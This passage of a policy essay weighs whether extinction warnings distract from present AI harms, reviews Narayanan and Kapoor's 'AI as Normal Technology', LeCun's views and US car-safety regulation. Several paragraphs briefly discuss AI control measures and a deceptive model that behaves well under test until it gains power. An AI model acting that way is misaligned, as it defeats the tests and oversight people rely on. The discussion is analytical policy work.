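The critics' most popular argument is that talk of doom benefits AI companies. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. The fullest version of the argument is in *AI's False Gods*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025).

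According to the AI Now Institute, people who promise that AGI will cure diseases and people who warn that it will end humanity both describe flawed products as all-powerful. Investors then put in large sums, and politicians who believe AGI is coming try to make sure the United States gets it before China, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. Public debate narrows to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. A nurse who wants a say in how her hospital uses AI has no place in that debate, because people who understand the technology are treated as experts on everything.

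The institute supports its scepticism about AGI with an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was whether current approaches would be enough, so a researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within a decade from a new method.

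*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether each one causes the next. One step is that warnings about extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted investors and also made more people worry about where the technology was going. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Companies talk a good deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

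The argument holds up better when it turns to executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that they could distract from current harms, and the Seoul pledge provides some support for this because it left companies to judge their own models. Such a promise costs little today, whereas a strict law on biased hiring software or stolen training data would cost money immediately.

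But the industry's political spending does not fit the theory that it wants governments to focus on catastrophe. Leading the Future, a $125 million American political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law about severe risks from frontier models. If the industry found such laws a convenient distraction, the fund would have little reason to oppose one of their sponsors. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so the companies disagree about what helps them.

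The critics may still be right that warnings about extinction make AI products sound impressive. There is some direct evidence on the separate question of whether these warnings lead governments to neglect present harms.

### What survey experiments can test

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether frightening news about the future makes people care less about the present. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

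Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. For these texts, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated several possible outcomes. In the third experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

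Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential harm might end humanity. Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

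The results on distraction were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they reduced the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some differences would have appeared by chance. After they corrected for this, that reduction narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such reduction. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

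*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is sensible because the experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people had read five short items. The critics complain about years of coverage, which might wear down interest in a way one sitting cannot show. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and they may not represent the public, although Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for ideology and gender.

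A more basic limit is that a person can rate two dangers equally highly, but a government has limited time to divide between them. A parliamentary committee that holds hearings on extinction may have less time for deepfakes even if it stays just as worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the study as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted but leaving open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

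### What the public worries about

Polling gives little sign that the public is preoccupied with catastrophic AI risk. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to communicate AI risks to the public, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. Campaigners who cite its results say that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about that danger became more common. Such a large fall calls for some caution, because two polls can differ in their wording and samples. In the Seismic survey, 60% of respondents worried that AI would replace human relationships.

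*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why warnings about extinction have not moved people to act. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and see no obvious connection between extinction and their daily lives. They become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team, some of whose members work at the Seismic Foundation, tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that the results support this explanation.

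A British trial in March 2026 had a similar result. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

These findings complicate the critics' argument. If most people care little about the risk of extinction, it is unlikely to be distracting the public from other concerns. It may still distract ministers and officials, who hear from company heads and researchers more often than from hiring managers or teenagers. The findings also give people who fear a catastrophe a practical reason to campaign about present harms, since a public that organises over deepfakes might later support rules for frontier models.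 Some campaigners now openly recommend this.

### What governments did before and after 2025

The idea that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms does not fit well with what governments did in 2023 and 2024, when they talked most about catastrophe, or with what they did after they lost interest. If it were right, they should have done little about present harms in the first period and more in the second.

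Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes internet companies responsible for illegal content and for protecting children, became law a week before the Bletchley summit. On the day the civil-society groups published their letter to Sunak, President Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, consumers and workers as well as dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict rules for AI systems used in hiring and lending, and separate rules for the developers of the most capable models. Officials had started on the British and European laws years earlier, as a defender of the crowding-out claim could point out, but interest in catastrophic risk did not stop them from finishing.

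The British critics had a better case on money. Sunak boasted that his government had invested £100 million in a taskforce for AI safety, more than any other country, and that taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government set up no comparable new body for people who had lost a job or been refused a loan because of an algorithm. But the money would not necessarily have gone to them otherwise. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in a new field, and he might have spent the money on computers or not spent it.

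Members of the House of Lords asked for a change of focus in 2024. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that they thought warnings about human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. They considered a catastrophe possible but less likely. The near-term problems they listed were cyber-attacks, sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. These priorities are closer to the programme the British institute adopted when it dropped the word "safety" from its name than to the one trade unions and human rights groups had wanted.

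After the political mood changed in 2025, some present harms got more attention. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May, two weeks before his government renamed the American AI Safety Institute. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. California passed the first state law on companion chatbots, and Britain extended its Online Safety Act to cover more chatbots after the scandal over Grok.

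Efforts to curb discrimination by AI fared worse. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the British institute stopped working on bias. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, postponing the duties on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and lending, until December 2027 at the earliest. The same amendments banned AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material from December 2026, according to the *National Law Review*.

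When governments turned away from catastrophic risk, much of their attention went to security and economic growth. Some went to present harms that involve children, sex or crime, on which politicians of most parties agree. Unfair decisions about jobs and loans received less attention than before, even though the summits had almost stopped discussing extinction. This suggests that the main rival of the civil-society agenda was the wish to build an AI industry quickly. The comparison cannot prove this, because the American government also changed hands in January 2025, and the new administration would probably have dropped Biden's rules on discrimination regardless of views on superintelligence.

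Academic research does not show much crowding out either. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Kasirzadeh uses this to argue that the public image of the field is too narrow, which seems right. But it fits poorly with her warning that a focus on extinction can crowd out other research, since that had evidently not happened in the journals. The review would miss some work on catastrophic risk, because companies and non-profits often publish their results without peer review.

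### Shared institutions and separate budgets

The Bletchley critics told Sunak that success with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". People with different views about extinction agree. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* doubts that a superintelligence will wipe us out but argues that work on present concerns, such as military misuse of AI, can also counter longer-term dangers. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take the risk of extinction seriously and also recommend working on present harms. Brookings hopes that research on how today's models fail will provide clues about future ones.

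As part of the shared institutions, Kasirzadeh wants developers to test any system used where safety or rights are at stake, and to publish a description of how it works. She also proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one pilots use, and expert panels that would audit models and publish warnings. She points out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine all learned to build in spare capacity, monitor continuously and change their rules as evidence came in. Aircraft inspections, for example, were crude at first and became strict only after decades of learning from failures. She also thinks visible success with today's problems would make people more willing to fund work on distant ones.

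This is persuasive for any measure that gives outsiders knowledge of a model or power over its developer. If a law let inspectors see how a company trained a model and what happened in its internal tests, they could find out why a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, and also whether the model had tried to deceive its testers. The disclosure rules that Gebru and her colleagues demanded in 2023 would have helped the people whose letter they were criticising. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies, and that neither trusts companies to take responsibility on their own.

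Other measures address only one kind of harm. A rule that websites must remove a fake nude within 48 hours does nothing to stop a model from helping someone design a virus. A specialist in employment discrimination cannot easily judge whether a model's advice on growing bacteria is accurate, and a biologist with a security clearance can do little for an applicant who has been turned down for a job. An institute that can hire only one of them has to choose between the two concerns.

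Present harms and catastrophic risks also compete for other resources that are fixed in the short run, such as parliamentary time or a regulator's annual budget. Over several years these limits are looser, because a parliament that cares about AI can create a second committee or pay for more inspectors. Critics who complain that a particular institute neglects bias may therefore be right about that institute but wrong to conclude that the government as a whole would do more about bias if it cared less about catastrophe.

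Price would like one community to work on both, and cites an argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that present decisions about a technology can constrain later ones. For instance, a government that lets companies keep their training methods secret today may find it harder to demand access once those companies are richer and hospitals and banks depend on their models. That is a good reason to start with present harms, provided the new institutions also get the powers they would need to deal with larger ones. Regulators can learn from a near-miss database only about failures that have already begun to happen and that someone has noticed and reported.

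## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Unlike most people who want governments to put present harms first, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a detailed forecast of how AI will develop. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free speech at Columbia University, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI with the kinds of tools and institutions that worked for earlier technologies, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

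### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building applications with it, and getting people to use them. Narayanan gives an example from programming in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are the invention, and a code editor that runs on one is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and might end, much later, with everyone using software made just for them.

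Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital needs much longer to find out whether it can trust the model with patients. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Hospitals are cautious because of failures like this, and because regulators often require it.

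Adoption can be slow even where safety is not a concern. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then.

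### Power and control

Many people who warn about superintelligence place mice, chimpanzees, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above us. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale is misleading because what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools, more knowledge and large organisations.

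Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but a loss of control would also require AI systems to turn that capability into power. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they try to ensure that a powerful system has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from getting the power. A bank's program that can only delay a payment for an hour cannot do much damage, however good it is at spotting fraud.

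"AI as Normal Technology" lists many ways to limit what an AI system can do without relying on it to have good values. Auditors can test the system before and during use, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves oddly. A fail-safe puts a faulty system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. For example, an agent that books a weekend in Lisbon could have a payment card with a low limit, no access to the traveller's work email, and permission to make only bookings that the traveller can cancel.

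Narayanan and Kapoor argue against having a person approve every action an AI takes, because they expect that person to start approving everything without looking, or the company to lose customers to a less careful rival. But the same competition could weaken other controls, such as limits on what an agent can access, because an agent that can use someone's email and bank account is more useful than one that can't. They reply that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation should strengthen the incentive to control AI well.

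Their optimism also depends on their claim that AI will not be much more capable than people who work with AI. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters because a limit on the travel agent's card does little good if the agent can talk its owner into raising it. Experiments have already cast some doubt on that prediction.

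### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Much as product safety law does, Narayanan and Kapoor make the companies that develop and deploy a system mainly responsible for preventing accidents. They argue that customers will often punish a careless company, and that regulators should step in when customers do not. The exception that worries them is a company so large that its failure would hurt everyone, such as one whose AI agent ran almost all consumer devices and wiped their data. They see this risk as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that dominant.

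An arms race could make accidents more likely if careless companies drove careful ones out of business. This happened in the American meatpacking, mining and steamboat industries, because customers could not judge safety and companies did not pay for the harm they caused. Inspections, labels and liability changed that. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and later shut down.

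Social media went differently. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. This is an important limit on their optimism, since ordinary product rules work much better for the uses that resemble cars.

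"AI as Normal Technology" sees less reason for countries to undercut each other on safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country with the lax rules. It compares this to nuclear power, which didn't set off a race between countries as nuclear weapons did. But the argument applies only to accidents that stay local, so it doesn't cover a program that copies itself across the internet. The paper also leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to hurry.

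Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of misuse is phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake message to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the customer is a marketer or a thief, because the request doesn't reveal what the email is for. Training a chatbot to refuse therefore helps only when a request looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, though they still think refusals are useful against casual attackers. But phishing favours their argument because the request looks innocent, and a model can more easily recognise the danger in a request for instructions to make a nerve agent.

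"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper compares this to the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact.

In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system so much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

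This is a good answer to a system that fails openly, but a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help catch it lying. The asteroid comparison is less reassuring here, because a deceptive model might behave differently during a test, while YR4's course did not depend on whether astronomers were watching. The astronomers also responded to a 2% risk by taking more measurements, and many safety researchers want governments to fund the same kind of work on AI.

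### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose resilience and reject nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to absorb, resist and recover from harm, whatever its source. Nonproliferation means limiting who may build or obtain powerful AI models, for example by requiring licences, restricting chip exports, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

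They do not think a compromise would work, because a defence against one future can make another worse. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to license only a handful of companies to build it, so that a government can watch them. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it to get rich or powerful, and the same policy would give those companies a great deal of power. It would also make Acemoglu's Corporation X easier to create.

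Having few suppliers also creates a single point of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of businesses relied on one AI model, an attacker could use a single weakness in it against all of them. And a country that had relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if someone leaked one.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that weighing the two futures by their probabilities does not help, because there are no past cases of AI catastrophe to calculate the odds from. It therefore favors policies that do some good, or at least no harm, whichever forecast is right. Examples are research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, and rules that require companies to report failures. It also argues that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable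 people can reject.

One recommendation in "AI as Normal Technology" does not pass this test. The paper urges governments to promote competition, partly through open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises them to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government cannot recall an open model once people all over the world have copies.

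They also do not endorse every kind of product regulation. They agree with the scholars Marchant and Stevens that rules requiring someone to identify the risks before release suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to foresee. They think liability is better, but worry that courts will struggle to establish what caused an injury and that the threat of lawsuits will discourage useful products.

### One cyberattack under both policies

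Suppose a gang wants to lock a hospital's patient records for ransom, and a new AI model could find a flaw in the records software that would let the gang in.

Under nonproliferation, only a few licensed companies may run such a model. The gang applies to one of them for an account and the company turns it down. If this works, every hospital is safe without doing anything. But the gang might steal a copy of the model, split its plan into harmless-looking requests, or wait a few months for a foreign developer to release something just as good. In any of these cases, the flaw would still be there and the hospital's defences would be no better.

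Under a policy of resilience, the company that makes the records software gets access to the model too. Being able to search its own source code gives it an advantage over the gang, and it finds the flaw and releases a fix. A public fund pays a technician to install the fix. The hospital limits what each employee can open, so when a receptionist falls for a fake email, the gang sees her appointment list but not the records. If the gang gets further, the hospital restores its files from a backup.

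These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI. But thousands of hospitals have to install them, and the gang needs to find only one that hasn't. The period between the model's release and the repairs is also dangerous. A government could combine the two policies by delaying the release for a few weeks while software makers look for flaws, but this would help only if the hospitals used the time to install the fixes.

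### Do AI risks need extraordinary intervention?

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this question in a 2026 response to the journalist Derek Thompson, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its risks were abnormal, because models develop dangerous abilities that their makers do not expect. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" measures to stop companies from selling some products.

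Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. They do not rule out extraordinary measures, but they want stronger reasons for them. Even the ordinary approval of medicines before sale is somewhat extraordinary by the first standard, so a critic who wants AI regulated like medicine is asking for more than Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal.

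Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that nonproliferation would have to become stricter and stricter. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability secret, a government might have to ban open-weight models, approve every release, and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say how far they would go.

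Critics also recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a useful warning, but we cannot judge how dangerous AI will be from the fact that encryption turned out well.

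Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the essay that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They think government action might have reduced the damage. They also think AI could upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they thought a rumoured order on voluntary testing, much like the one Trump signed in June, could give defenders time to prepare.

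Governments have done little to build resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame the weakness of ordinary American policymaking. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to get warnings to thousands of local organisations. Somebody can block or delay the work at each step. By contrast, a president can restrict a few companies with an order, and many people find this morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

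This explanation is convincing, but it also weakens their recommendation. A well-run resilience programme may be better than nonproliferation, but a government that runs such programmes badly may not have that option. In that case, the few months' delay from nonproliferation could be the best protection a small hospital gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this means that hospitals and taxpayers pay to guard against a danger that developers have increased. Product liability would make developers pay instead. A government could combine the two approaches by taxing developers to fund the defences, although a high tax might put off smaller competitors.

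Paul Ohm made a related criticism in a sympathetic review published in June 2026 in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review each other's work. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and do too little about the wealth and power of the technology companies. He would address the profit motive directly, because he sees it as the obvious reason advanced AI might cause runaway harm.

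### Yann LeCun's jet engine

Engineers often make a simpler argument, that people make a machine safe by building it and correcting its faults. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made this argument in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he marvels that a two-engine jet can carry people halfway around the world. Engineers made jet engines safe by refining them for decades, not by discovering a general principle. LeCun says engine manufacturers have no separate safety group because a better engine is also a safer one, and he concludes that AI does not need special safety provisions either.

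In another statement, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920, years before anyone had built one. He accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aircraft have, but says they "will not wipe out humanity".

LeCun is right that engineers learn much from working machines. But his account of aviation leaves out the regulators who certify an engine before airlines may use it and the investigators who study crashes. Jet engines became reliable under one of the strictest product safety regimes in the world. He also assumes that after every mistake, people will still be able to correct the next one. Those who fear a catastrophe doubt this.

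LeCun also agreed in the same interview that large language models are not controllable. He is confident in a different kind of AI, which would choose its actions to meet an objective within built-in guardrails. By 2026 he was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he says that current methods need several conceptual breakthroughs. He expects machines to match human intelligence in every field eventually, but thinks people will still direct them, much as a professor directs doctoral students. Even if he is right, that is little evidence about the safety of the agents that companies are now building from language models.

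### Is "normal" true by definition?

Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity a normal technology even though it changed almost everything about daily life, so it is hard to see what AI would have to do to count as abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem. It suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to progress gradually over a few decades until it can replace people in much of what they do.

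Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) partly agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many readers will find their thesis "almost tautological", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They say their core claim is that AI affects society through a long chain of steps after a company develops it, and that people can intervene at each step. On this view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, since their argument never depended on the speed of technical progress.

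That makes the thesis hard to test, but events could disprove some parts of it, such as the predictions about forecasting and persuasion and the claim that organisations will be slow to use AI for dangerous tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help. They still doubt that this would produce a superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. An AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial.

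A similar problem affects the claim that AI will not become more intelligent than people who use AI. If an AI system does nearly all the work and a person signs the result, the pair is as capable as the system alone, but this does not show that the person is in control.

Ohm likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on those who say AI will be unlike anything before it. That is reasonable in an argument about what will happen, but less helpful to an official deciding how much to spend on precautions, since people insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire.

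### Slow adoption and fast attackers

Another objection is that the whole argument assumes slow adoption. Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, who felt he had misunderstood them on points including the speed of adoption. They insist that releasing a product is different from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

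They also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2026, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational change. A gang can try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need a committee to approve the software that would stop the gang. So although slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, it can be dangerous when defenders are the ones slow to adopt.

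Their answer on misalignment, however, assumes that a system will have to prove reliable on small tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If companies give agents wide access sooner, their answer offers little reassurance.

### When the attacker has the advantage

Cybersecurity suits their argument because the same tool often helps both attackers and defenders. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are freely available, and defenders have made good use of them. Biology may be different. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in an afternoon, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes months, during which a contagious germ keeps spreading.

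Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information is only one part of a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each of these points. They recommend that companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, that authorities track dangerous materials, and that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures would also help against terrorists who do not use AI.

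This is sensible, and few safety researchers would oppose it. But screening DNA orders is a way of denying people access to something dangerous, so in biology their version of resilience includes a kind of nonproliferation. That is consistent with what they say about uranium, because DNA, unlike a model, is a physical product that someone has to make. The weak point is practical skill. The need for it has protected the public, partly because it is hard to learn from a book. If a model can help an amateur work through failed experiments, that protection weakens, and safety depends more on every supplier checking its orders.

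## The car model: design standards, recalls and liability

Acemoglu compared today's frontier models to a car with no working brakes. American law gets carmakers to fit working brakes without requiring an official to approve each new car design before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards, the government can order a recall, and injured people can sue. Many proposals for regulating AI include a version of at least one of these tools.

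### How American car regulation works

Until the mid-1960s the federal government set almost no safety rules for private cars, and officials and carmakers mostly blamed crashes on bad driving. But doctors and engineers who studied injuries found that people often died because they hit something inside the car, such as a rigid steering column, so a better design could save them even if they drove badly. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, took up this argument in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to him before a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, a year in which about 51,000 people died on American roads.

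The act lets the government set minimum standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now does. Most are performance standards, which specify a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must be able to stop within 70 metres in a test, whatever brakes it uses.

The maker then certifies its own cars, usually with a label on the driver's door frame. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, the maker may have to pay a fine and recall it.

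A car can pass every test and still be dangerous, so the act also applies to defects that no standard covers. Drivers send complaints to NHTSA, and makers have to report deaths and injuries that people blame on their cars. If a pattern appears, NHTSA investigates and can order a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners and repair the cars for free.

Lawsuits sometimes expose a defect that this system misses. In the 2000s General Motors sold small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. After Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010, an engineer working for her parents' lawyer bought a replacement switch and found that it differed from the one in her car, although both had the same part number. General Motors had changed the part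 without recalling the cars it had already sold. It recalled about 2.6 million of them in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Courts have also widened what carmakers must design for. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that because crashes are foreseeable, a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The court rejected the company's argument that it did not have to protect people in a collision because nobody buys a car in order to crash it. Victims can usually sue even if the car met every federal standard.

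European governments check cars earlier. Under a system called type approval, a maker submits a sample of each new model to a national authority, which arranges the tests and issues a certificate valid throughout the European Union. The maker must then show that the cars it builds match the sample. Type approval did not stop Volkswagen from selling millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

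### How much safer did regulation make cars?

In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the latest full-year rate at 1.10, with 36,640 deaths. The rate has fallen 80% since 1966, and only 2014 had a lower one. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), but the second half of the year is usually more dangerous.

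Regulation does not deserve all the credit, because most of the fall in the death rate since the early 1920s, when it was above 20, came before there were any federal standards. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* uses crash records to estimate how much each safety feature reduced the risk of death, and then how many more people would have died each year without it. It found 31 kinds of technology that save lives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Together they saved 613,501 people between 1960 and 2012, and seat belts saved more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

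Kahane estimates that vehicle safety features saved 27,621 lives in 2012. About 34,000 people died on American roads that year, so without those features the toll would have been about 61,000, and the rate would have been about 2.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles instead of 1.1. Safer cars therefore cut deaths by almost half. But even a rate of 2.1 would have been more than 60% below the 1966 rate. Likely reasons include better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care.

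Even the part that safer cars explain is not all due to regulation. Carmakers had introduced some safety features before any standard required them. Seat belts help only people who wear them, and few Americans did until states began to fine those who didn't. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove more recklessly in safer cars, cancelling out the benefit of the rules. Later research has generally found a much smaller effect.

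The standards still appear to be worth their cost. A newer NHTSA study, summarised by Collision Repair Magazine, estimates that they prevented 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019 and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, against costs of about $1 trillion. NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, but even if the true benefits were only a fifth as large, they would be more than three times the costs.

Two features of this record matter for AI. First, design rules were only part of what made driving safer. People in Britain drive similar cars, yet fewer than half as many die per mile as in the United States. Second, standards take a long time. NHTSA first proposed requiring airbags or similar protection in 1969, but airbags did not become mandatory in all new cars until the late 1990s. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that NHTSA more recently delayed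 by two years a rule on automatic emergency braking that it expects to prevent 362 deaths a year. Cars change slowly enough for a late rule to be useful, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times before a standard for it is ready.

### The EU AI Act as product law

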